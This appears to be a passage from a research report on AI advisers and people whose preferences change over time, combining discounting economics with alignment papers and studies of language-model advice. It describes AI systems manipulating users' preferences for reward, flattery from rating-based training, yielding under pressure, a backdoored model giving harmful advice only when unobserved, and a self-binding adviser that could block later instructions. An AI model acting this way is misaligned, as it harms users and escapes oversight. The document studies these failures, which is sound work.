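Repeating a choice with the same calendar dates shows whether the person reverses their decision, and repeating it with the same delays shows whether they now judge the future differently. But the person with noisy forecasts tends to give the same three answers as the hyperbolic person, so the questions can't distinguish them.

Offering people a way to commit to a choice helps distinguish some of the explanations. A sophisticated hyperbolic person will pay on day 0 to lock in a choice. A person with noisy forecasts won't, because they expect to know more on day 10 and want to be free to use what they learn. According to Gabaix and Laibson, most experiments find only a weak taste for commitment and little willingness to pay for it. This fits their noisy-forecast account, but a naive hyperbolic person wouldn't pay either.

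Poor forecasting alone can't explain why someone pays for a commitment. But paying doesn't show that they would otherwise reverse their choice. They may expect to resist temptation but find resisting unpleasant, as in Toussaert's experiment.

Forecasting errors should shrink when people have more experience or more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people who had to wait an hour before dividing up a task chose more patiently than people who decided at once. They also cite work in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little when a task with the same timing resembled foraging. A fixed discount function doesn't predict either result. But time to think might also help people resist temptation, so the first result doesn't clearly show that people's forecasts improved rather than their self-control.

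A sharper test uses rewards that are good but worse than usual for their kind. Suppose rewards of one kind are worth 1 on average, and a particular one is worth 0.5. A person with noisy forecasts expects something close to the average when the reward is far away. If k is 0.1, their average forecast is 0.75 from ten days away and falls to 0.5 as the reward arrives. A discounter who knows the reward's value would never value it more when it was further away.

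An AI system that only watches what the person does on day 10 gets none of this evidence. To get it, the system would have to ask about the same dates in advance, offer a lock, or give the person better information and see whether the choice changes. The last two could also influence the behaviour the system is trying to interpret.

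## Which of a person's changing preferences should an AI adviser serve?

An AI adviser can deal with a time-inconsistent person without being inconsistent itself. To the adviser, the person is part of the environment, and an environment can contain anything whose behaviour follows a rule. In the running example, the adviser only has to predict that the person will plan on day 0 to wait, but will take the 10 on day 10. The impossibility result for reward functions doesn't rule out this prediction, because the adviser can predict a choice without ranking the options as the person does.

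The adviser also needs an objective of its own. A designer who wants it to serve the person must decide what counts as serving them, but no single reward function agrees with every self. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss including the person's current preferences in the state. The adviser can then distinguish between selves, but the designer still has to specify whose ranking counts. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once the designer has chosen how to score each complete history of events and preferences, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state records that history. This result doesn't determine which scoring the designer should choose.

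### A lock and its key

Suppose that on day 0 the person asks the adviser to lock the 10 away so that they have to wait for the 12. The adviser does so and keeps the key. On day 10 the person asks for the key. Nothing unexpected has happened since day 0, and if the adviser hands over the key, the person will take the 10.

| Whose preferences the adviser serves | Day 0: lock the 10 away? | Day 10: hand over the key? |
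|---|---|---|
| The present self | yes | yes |
| The first self, kept fixed | yes | no |
| The person without their present bias | yes | no |
| Only what no self opposes | no verdict | no verdict |
| A weighted sum of all the selves | depends on the weights | depends on the weights |

Serving the present self respects the person's authority over their own life. The person who asks for the key on day 10 is the one who has to go without the 10, and an adviser that refuses them overrules an adult about their own reward. But an adviser that hands over the key on request can't help people who want to be protected from their own later choices. A sophisticated person can predict on day 0 that the adviser will give in, so they would do better to leave the key with a strict friend.

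If the adviser keeps to the first self's preferences, the person gets the help they asked for, and they asked for it because they foresaw day 10. But day 0 is special only because the adviser started work then. If the person is hyperbolic with k = 1, an adviser that started on day 8 would serve a self who already prefers the 10, so it would refuse to lock the 10 away. The starting date matters even more over longer periods, since few people at 60 would want to follow the instructions they gave at 20.

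The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, who analysed the coupon for four films, judge a person's welfare from a long-run perspective, in which every reward still lies in the future. For quasi-hyperbolic weights, this means dropping the factor b and keeping d. With d = 1, the adviser compares 10 with 12 on every day, so it keeps the key no matter when it started work. The argument for dropping b is that it affects only choices that involve the present moment, and each self favours a different moment.

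This assumes that the extra weight on the present is a mistake, which the person on day 10 may deny. The criterion also depends on which curve the adviser fits to the person's choices. A hyperbolic curve has no factor b to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to ask how the person ranks two rewards that are both very far away. The hyperbolic weights on such rewards are almost equal, so the person prefers the larger one however much later it comes. Suppose the 12 arrived 20 days after the 10. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.98, the long-run value of the 12 is 12 × 0.98²⁰ = 8.0, so the adviser would favour the 10. With the hyperbolic curve, the adviser would favour the 12, even though both curves predict the same reversal in the original example.

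Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, also economists, avoid deciding which self is mistaken. In their approach, one option is better than another only if the person would never, in any circumstances, choose the other when both are available. If the later reward were 25, every self would choose it, and the adviser could recommend waiting on any day. The selves choose differently between the 10 and the 12, so neither option is better. This approach never uses an outsider's opinion to favor one self over another. But it doesn't rank the options when the selves conflict, and the adviser must still either hand over the key or keep it.

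The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead count all the selves, by taking a weighted average of their utilities. This seems fair when a decision affects many selves, and it makes the trade-off between them explicit. But the result depends heavily on how we compare the selves. If we give the selves of days 0 to 10 equal weight and add up the values they assign, the 10 scores 30.2 and the 12 scores 25.2. Most of the gap comes from the day-10 self, for whom the options differ by 4. For each self from day 0 to day 5, they differ by less than 0.1. If each self gets one vote instead, the 12 wins by six votes to four, with one self indifferent. We can't tell from the person's choices which method is right, because doubling all of one self's values would leave that self's choices unchanged.

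Carroll and colleagues raise two further problems for Pettigrew's view. First, if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans. Second, a self's utilities may already include how much it cares about the person's other selves, and then it is unclear what the separate weights should add.

### Freezing or balancing two rewards

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks what a consistent version of an inconsistent person would want. The person in his model receives a short-term reward and a long-term reward, discounts the short-term one faster, and restarts both discounts at every turn. The person who chose each day between play (a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5) and work (a reward of 0.3, with a factor of 0.9) fits this model.

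One way to make this person consistent is to freeze their preferences, so that later selves keep using the first self's weights for each date. The person would play once and then work forever. Armstrong objects, much as Pitis did, that this soon becomes equivalent to forgetting the short-term reward.

Another way is to give both rewards the same discount factor. Armstrong expects this to make the short-term reward far too important in long-term plans. This happens in the example, because playing is worth more per day than working. If both factors are 0.9, always playing is worth 5 and always working is worth 3, so the person never works. Any other common factor gives the same result.

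Armstrong's third option starts from how people see their own lives. Someone who regards a short-term pleasure as a sin may want to get rid of it, but someone who regards it as a harmless quirk may want about as much of it as before. The designer would look at how the person typically lives and choose a consistent reward that leads to a similar life with less waste. This avoids both extremes, but it relies on the person's current life being roughly what they want. A naive person in the example never starts work, so a reward that reproduced this pattern would preserve the procrastination.

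In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing seems correct by definition, because an agent that follows a utility function now, and has to design a new agent now, should design it to follow that same function. This is a good account of what the day-0 self would order. But by the same argument, the day-10 self should order an adviser that opens the lock. The argument gives no self a reason to accept an adviser that another self ordered.

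### Is the reversal a mistake?

Much of economics uses exponential discounting as the standard of rational choice. If that standard were right, the adviser could treat the person's reversal as an error and correct it. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender makes the best case he can for the standard and then rejects it.

The case for exponential discounting as the standard of rationality relies on three properties that Halevy tested: stationarity, time consistency and time invariance. Any two of them imply the third. With the usual axioms, stationarity implies exponential discounting, so a defender of the standard needs to show that a rational person must be both time-consistent and time-invariant.

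The usual argument for consistency is that other people can exploit anyone who lacks it. Suppose the person in the running example owns a claim to the 10. On day 0 they would pay a small fee to swap it for a claim to the 12, and on day 10 they would pay another to swap back. They would end up with their original claim and have lost both fees. Callender replies that this requires a trader who knows when the person will change their mind and what they will pay, and we rarely meet such traders.

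He also thinks that consistency demands too much of people who change. Buying a bright orange car because you wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. Requiring consistency only in a person's deepest preferences, such as a wish for whichever ice cream they will enjoy most, would make the standard impossible to test by experiment, because a modeller could explain any reversal by finding some deeper preference that stayed the same.

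The argument for time invariance is that the date alone is no reason to value something more or less. Callender accepts that this is plausible if we set aside everything that comes with the passage of time, including ageing, uncertainty and the approach of death. Real people can't set these things aside, so it is unclear why preferences that exclude such things should guide them.

People who discount exponentially can still be imprudent. Callender describes a steep exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. Conversely, steep hyperbolic discounting may be sensible for someone whose food, housing or safety is uncertain. He suggests that in such cases policymakers should ask why people live in these conditions instead of trying to correct their discounting.

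So the adviser can't infer from the shape of a discount curve that the day-10 self is mistaken. But Callender accepts that the exponential standard has some force when little changes between the plan and the action, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning. The lock case is similar, since the person learns nothing and changes little in ten days. Callender's objections are therefore weaker against keeping the key than against holding someone to a plan for decades.

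### An adviser that copies the person's discounting

If a designer tries to avoid choosing between the selves by giving the adviser the person's own discount function, which restarts each day, the adviser will have the same conflict as the person. On day 0 it ranks the 12 first, but it can predict that on day 10 it will rank the 10 first and hand over the key. So on day 0 it can't rely on its later self to carry out the plan it considers best.

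If this adviser is sophisticated, it has a reason to seek its own commitment device. It could give the key to a third party on day 0, or disable its own ability to open the lock. Either step would do little harm here, but a more powerful AI system with the same kind of discount would have a reason to restrict its later selves in general, and those restrictions could also block instructions people later give it. A designer who assumes that any rational AI system has time-consistent preferences would overlook this risk.

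An adviser that gives each date a fixed weight can predict the person's preference reversals without sharing them. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, provided that the person can't switch it off. If the adviser is an app that the person can delete, it can hold them to the plan only for as long as they keep it.

### When the adviser can change the person

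An adviser can also change what a person prefers. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and order fast food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but at the time of her first request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

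Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states of the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states of the person, which include anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions for the AI system;
- a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI system's action;
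- a reward function for each cognitive state.

Each reward function can score every step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent how Alice, while on a diet, would rate the meals she later enjoys.

In the main numerical example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he believes them at the next step, and if it doesn't, he returns to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone, while believing Bob assigns 100 and −100 respectively. The table totals the rewards over ten steps, starting with ordinary Bob.

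| Policy | Each step judged by Bob as he is then | Every step judged by ordinary Bob | Every step judged by believing Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show the theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

No policy is best under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him lowers the total reward by 110 at the first step and raises it by 90 at each later step, so the total is higher in any episode of three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by RL optimize something close to this objective, because their reward is usually the user's engagement at each moment.

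They also prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the loss from changing the person is limited while the gain keeps growing.

Maximizing this objective can even mean acting against a preference that both selves share. In another of their examples, the uninfluenced self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, but the influenced self gives higher ratings to both options. Over three steps, leaving the person alone therefore earns only 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

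Judging everything by the final self makes influence even easier, because a self that the AI system has replaced no longer counts. Converting Bob is then worthwhile even in a one-step episode. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots in which people rate or compare responses after reading them. A chatbot can improve its ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, and depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole response rather than a word or part of a word, RLHF looks more like an objective that considers only the next step.

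An AI system that uses the initial self's judgements gets no reward for pleasing a self it has created, but it can lock preferences in. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him the theories and to convert him again if he loses interest. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he would ask for more of them.

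A person's initial self can also want something that changes the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but hates it once he becomes one. An AI system that serves his original ambition keeps pushing him to write, even though he now rates his life at −10 per step.

They compare eight objectives in all. The table assumes that Bob starts out in his ordinary state and Derek starts out ambitious.

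| Objective | Who judges each step | Shows Bob the theories? | Pushes Derek to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person as they are at that step | yes | no |
| Final reward | the person as they are at the end | yes | yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | the person as they were at the start | no | yes |
| Natural shifts | the selves the person would have had without the AI system | no | yes |
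| Constrained real-time reward | as for real-time reward, but the AI system must leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | no | no |
| Myopic reward | the present self, looking only one step ahead | no | yes |
| Privileged reward | one self that the designer chooses | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | every self the person could become | no | no |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows only policies that every possible self considers at least as good as inaction, and among these it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Both future selves would rather have either career than stay stuck, so the AI system may encourage either one. In many other cases, ParetoUD allows only inaction.

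In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future. Many people would want the AI system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues give the two examples exactly the same numbers, so no objective that uses only the numbers can do both. The two objectives that leave Bob and Derek alone therefore leave Diana alone too. The designer could give priority to energetic Diana in one case and ordinary Bob in the other, but would have to make that judgement separately for each situation.

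Shortening the AI system's horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It can remove influence that raises the system's reward only after many steps, but a system with a short horizon still chooses clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. Such a system may also act as if its horizon were longer. If a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole session, and its designers repeatedly retrain it on the results, it can gradually approach the policy that long-term planning would have found.

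These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and can say what inaction means. In the lock example, the same selves with the same preferences get opposite results depending on whether the lock is already in place when the adviser starts, because that changes what inaction does. On day 0, doing nothing leaves the 10 available, and the day-10 self would object to a lock, so ParetoUD doesn't allow one. If the lock is already in place on day 10, doing nothing leaves it shut. The day-0 self would object to opening it, so ParetoUD keeps it shut if that self still counts.

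### Time, experience and influence

Knowing why a person's preferences changed sometimes makes it easier for the adviser to choose which ones to serve. The advice should differ depending on whether the cause was the passage of time alone, new information or experience, or the adviser's own influence.

If nothing has changed since day 0 except the date, the request for the key gives the adviser no new reason to open the lock. The day-0 self asked for the lock because it expected this request. That is a good reason to withhold the key, though not a conclusive one, since the day-10 self still loses something it values. The adviser can reduce the conflict by settling the terms with the person on day 0, including what would justify an early release.

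One possible term is a delay between asking for the key and getting it. A person with quasi-hyperbolic weights b = 0.5 and d = 1 changes their mind only on day 10, so a one-day delay is enough, because the 12 will have arrived by the time they get the key. The hyperbolic person with k = 1 already prefers the 10 on day 7 and could ask for the key then, so the delay would have to be at least four days.

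New information can make the earlier and later selves agree. Suppose the person learns on day 9 that a bill is due on day 10, and that paying it late will cost 5. Waiting now brings 12 − 5 = 7, which is less than 10 even without discounting. If the adviser had asked about this case on day 0, the person would have wanted the lock to open. Such cases seem to be common. Callender reports that 43.4% of subjects in Janssens and colleagues' field experiment in rural Nigeria were time-inconsistent, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. Inconsistency without violating stationarity was associated with a shortage of cash after unexpected falls in income. An adviser that treated every reversal as weakness of will would refuse people money when they had good reason to need it.

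*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from genuine changes in values. If people only discover what they wanted all along, the adviser can serve the preferences they would have with full information. If their values drift, or they decide to change them, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and more information won't settle which to serve.

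The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose such an experience by the usual method of comparing expected values. Pettigrew's weighted average is partly a response to this problem, but Carroll and colleagues note that Paul didn't find it convincing.

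An adviser can tell someone how other people felt after having children, but parenthood may have given those people the values they judge it by. In this case, it seems better for the adviser to explain how the person's possible selves disagree and let the person decide, without holding them to an earlier plan. In the running example, by contrast, the day-10 self knows nothing about the 10 that the day-0 self didn't know, so it can't claim to know better from experience.

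When the adviser itself caused the change, the person's approval is poor evidence that the advice was good. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how the person's reward function develops under the AI system's policy with how it would have developed if the system had not acted. They also discuss two tests for whether a nudge is legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if people judge afterwards that it made them better off, a test Bob's conversion would pass. Pettigrew requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, which rules out Bob's conversion but also Diana's exercise.

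An adviser trained on the person's ratings might avoid a conflict over the key by convincing them on day 0 that they don't need a lock. The person would then have no complaint on day 10. To detect this, a designer would need a record of what the person wanted before the adviser began to persuade them, and would need to keep it separate from the later ratings.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add limits on how an AI system may influence people to the DR-MDP. Like this report, they separate changes due to the passage of time from those due to context, a person's own actions, and interaction with others or with technology. They want a person's values to develop coherently, without manipulation, and with the person's approval on reflection. This is a more plausible aim than preventing all influence, since it could allow Diana's trainer to help her. But the designer still has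 to decide which self's approval counts, because believing Bob might, on reflection, approve of what happened to him.

Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences can change them. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. On day 10, the adviser could ask "Do you still want to wait for the 12, as you planned?" or "Do you want me to stop keeping the 10 from you?" If the person would answer yes to both, the adviser's choice of question determines which self it serves.

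## How do current AI assistants treat conflicts between immediate and long-term wishes?

People already ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questions like the one about the key. Researchers have tested these models in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some ask a model to choose between an earlier and a later reward as if the money were its own. Others ask what it would advise a user to do. A model that chooses the later reward for itself could still advise users to take the earlier one, so the first kind of test doesn't show what advice a model would give.

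### What models choose for themselves

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a task adapted from human experiments. Each of eight questions offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week. The one-week payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last, and the model had to name the first question at which it preferred to wait. A model that waits rather than take 19 cents discounts the later payment by at most 5% for the extra three weeks.

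They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and compared the average discount factors under the two instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction from the instructions. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also favoured earlier payments when told they were living through a disaster, and later ones when told they were finance ministers. No model changed its choices based on whether the prompt placed it in Iran, Europe or the United States.

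These are the models' own choices, and they're hard to interpret because a model has no use for 20 cents. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model how it knew its answer, it replied that it had no preferences and had used a model of common human decision-making, but a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. The task also uses only one pair of delays, so it can't detect a preference reversal. To detect one, the researchers would have to offer the same two payments further in the future, as Green and colleagues did with people. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

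If models imitate human patience, they do so inaccurately. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question test of discounting and found values of k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. Neither rate is high enough to cause a reversal in the running example, which requires a k above 0.2.

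A low k doesn't show that a model reasons well about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked their main model, the small Qwen3-4B, to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Of 30 models, only large commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

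### Changing a model's patience from inside

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. To find which layers determine Qwen3-4B's choice, Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activations from a run in which it chose one option into a run in which it chose the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This and several other methods pointed to the middle and upper layers.

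They then tried to change the choice directly through steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers (a vector) that points from short-term answers towards long-term ones. At the best layer, this multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, but slightly stronger steering damaged the model's writing. The preference was easiest to read at layer 26 but easiest to change at layers 19 to 22, so finding where a model represents a preference doesn't show where to alter it. This experiment, too, tested the model's own choices.

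*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) applied the same method to advice. In its test of the larger Qwen3-32B, a user who can take one sum now or another after a delay asks, "What should I choose?" Each setting in the table covers 768 such questions, with delays from one hour to ten years. The last column shows how many times larger the later sum had to be, on average, before the model recommended waiting.

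| Steering | Share of answers that recommend the later sum | Ratio needed to recommend waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Towards the long term | 80.4% | 1.12 |

In one question in eight, waiting brought no extra money, so even an adviser that didn't discount at all would have reason to recommend waiting in at most 87.5% of cases. The long-term setting comes close to that rate. A random vector of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

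The added vector was large, more than a third as long as the activations it changed. It may also represent more than patience, because the long-term answers used to build it tended to be more abstract and less urgent. Since the earlier sum was always available immediately, this test can't detect preference reversals either. Steering also makes the adviser more inclined to recommend waiting to every user, and gives it no information about whether a particular person asked on day 0 for help with waiting.

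### Advice under pressure

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested what happens when a user argues back. They had GPT-4o write 250 scenarios in which a person's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal, such as wanting extreme workouts while hoping to avoid injury. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B played the user and another played the adviser. For ten rounds, the user rejected any advice that took effort, asked for shortcuts and looked for reassurance. After each round, another model judged whether the adviser had moved from supporting the goal to supporting the preference.

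The adviser gave way more often as the conversation went on. Kelley and Riedl's estimates imply that each round multiplied the odds of its giving way by about 1.4. Giving the adviser a short profile of the user, with details such as age, job and personality, made no significant difference by itself. But when the user also drew on that profile to argue from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with general arguments.

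An adviser can therefore drift away from a goal stated in its instructions. It is less clear how much of this drift was a fault, because the adviser was also told to consider the user's immediate concerns, and the simulated user never relented. Each scenario also gave the adviser important facts that the user didn't know, such as what the goal would require, so the benchmark treats the immediate preference as partly a mistake. In the running example, the person who asks for the key on day 10 knows everything they knew on day 0, but the same scoring would still count handing it over as giving in. The simulated user also holds both conflicting wishes at once, so the benchmark doesn't test how an adviser responds to a change of mind.

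Giving a model more information about the user doesn't always make it more compliant. Kelley and Riedl also gave nine models 250 personal questions adapted from Reddit, with and without a user profile. The judge chose the personalised answer as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The drift over ten rounds therefore seems to come from sustained pressure and personal pleading, not simply from information about the user.

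Ordinary tests can miss short-sighted advice. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B to recommend quick fixes that harm the user later, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard ways of provoking hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish this version from a harmless one. Briefly training a small share of each version's parameters on examples of quick-fix advice did distinguish them, because the version with the hidden habit learned to give such advice more quickly. The researchers planted the habit themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such advice is in the assistants people use.

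### What happens after people get the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% followed the advice even on severe problems or when the stakes were high, and that the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a casual conversation.

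The trial shows that people take this advice seriously, although it relies on their own reports of what they did. It is weaker evidence that the advice was bad, because even good advice from one short conversation might not change a general measure of well-being within two weeks. It also doesn't show whether the advice favoured people's immediate or long-term wishes.

People's mood during a conversation with an AI can be a poor guide to whether they will benefit in the longer term. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants talked for a month with AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. Relationship-seeking systems improved people's mood at first, but this effect faded, and after a month there was no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

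### Why approval scores only one self

Suppose a developer trains an assistant by RLHF, using the rating a person gives at the end of each conversation. On day 0 the person asks the assistant to lock the 10 away, and on day 10 they ask for the key. The assistant complies and gets a top rating both times, so it learns to lock the 10 away and then to unlock it. The person ends up with the 10, as they would have without the assistant. If the lock has a fee, they end up worse off than without the assistant, even though they approved of every step.

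The present self gives each rating in this process and judges only the latest response, so no rating compares the two conversations. The day-10 rating can't include the day-0 self's disappointment, because nobody asks that self again.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that flattery and easy agreement are predictable results of such training. They point out that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, cite a large analysis in which users sometimes gave higher ratings to conversations where the assistant made personal decisions for them, such as by writing the full text of a sensitive personal message.

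Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Kelley and Riedl argue that a truly helpful system must learn to balance a user's conflicting goals, and they cite one such set of guidelines, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. But if approval is still the main training signal, it can lead a model to depart from such guidelines.

### A mode judged by later outcomes

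Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to choose it, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success immediately. Days or weeks after a conversation, developers would ask consenting users about things like regret, clarity and progress towards their goals.

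Because such answers are slow and expensive to collect, Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores single responses for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their later results. If a user keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them, a comforting answer may be harmless once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Only a signal that covers the whole period can penalise that delay.

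Anderson and colleagues expect the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic. In their design, the user chooses whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who reasons with them, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it must briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or evidence. The user can always overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. Developers would publish what each mode optimises for. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want auditors to check those too.

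The proposal would remove the most obvious fault of end-of-conversation ratings, but the developer would still have to choose which of the user's preferences over time to follow. In the running example, the result depends on when the developer asks the user.

| Time of the rating | What the person compares | Action that gets the better rating |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, after asking for the lock | 1.000 for the 12, 0.909 for the 10 | locking the 10 away |
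| Day 10, after asking for the key | 10 for the 10, 6 for the 12 | handing over the key |
| Day 12, in a follow-up | two rewards that are both in the past | depends on how the person values the past |

A discount function weights future rewards but doesn't determine how someone judges past ones. If the person on day 12 counts both amounts in full, they will wish they had waited, but they may not if they remember ten days of frustration more vividly than the extra 2. Either way, the follow-up adds a third self's judgement to those of the first two.

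The outcomes on Anderson and colleagues' list can also favour different selves. Regret is a later self's view of an earlier choice, while progress towards a goal measures success by the standard of whoever set the goal. Someone who gives up a plan to become a lawyer after discovering that they dislike the work may feel no regret yet have made no progress towards that goal. A developer who combines the two measures has to decide how to weight them.

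The advice can also cause the later approval. An assistant could reduce regret by helping the person get the 12, or by persuading them afterwards that the 10 was the better choice. This is the incentive to change the person that Carroll and colleagues described, but over a longer delay. In data from 1,015 people, Cheng and colleagues found that models biased towards a particular view led users to hand over more of their personal judgements.

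Even without such bias, repeated use may affect the ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Only some of the chatbots used information about the person. Changes in how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbots from that of answering the same questions each day. But it suggests a follow-up rating could partly measure familiarity with the assistant.

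A developer can reduce this problem by recording what users want before they get any advice and by assigning some users at random to the ordinary mode. Events are also safer evidence than opinions, because an assistant can more easily persuade someone that they did well than that they received the 12. But the events still have to be scored by someone's standard.

The decision to opt in is also made by only one of the person's selves. The day-0 self may choose a coach, and the day-10 self may then switch to a concierge who hands over the key. If switching is immediate and free, the coach mode helps only when the coach's argument changes the person's mind. On day 10, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the 12 at only 6, so the 10 leads by 4, which is a lot for a short explanation to overcome. With k = 0.25, the 12 is worth 9.6 and the gap is only 0.4, so a reminder of the plan might be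 enough. The freedom to overrule the assistant therefore protects people from paternalism but does not help the most impatient of them.

Naive people may never opt in, because they expect to carry out their plans without help. Those who opt in but leave the mode in annoyance may not answer the follow-up, which would make the mode look more successful than it is. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, but reply that current systems already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. This is a good reason to try the mode, but the paper argues for the design without testing it, so whether it would improve anyone's well-being is still unknown.

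### Agreeing on the terms in advance

An assistant built with current technology could have the following conversation about the lock. On day 0, the person writes, "Lock the 10 away. I want the 12." The assistant asks, "If you want the 10 when the time comes, should I follow what you say then or what you're telling me now?" The person replies that today's wish should count unless something new happens.

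The assistant has now asked which goal should take priority, while neither reward is within reach. Assistants seldom do this. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that language models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in whatever the user has left out. An assistant that guessed here would be choosing between the person's immediate and long-term wishes without telling them. Even an assistant that knows the answer may not follow it. The adviser in Kelley and Riedl's test had the user's goal in its instructions and still drifted from it under pressure.

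The assistant therefore suggests that it hand over the key immediately if the person shows that waiting will cost them more than 2, and otherwise four days after they ask. The threshold is 2 because a person who loses more than that by waiting ends up with less than 10. The four-day delay is the one worked out earlier for a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, who may ask for the key as early as day 7. An assistant that doesn't know the person's k could suggest a longer delay, but that would make the right to ask for the key less valuable.

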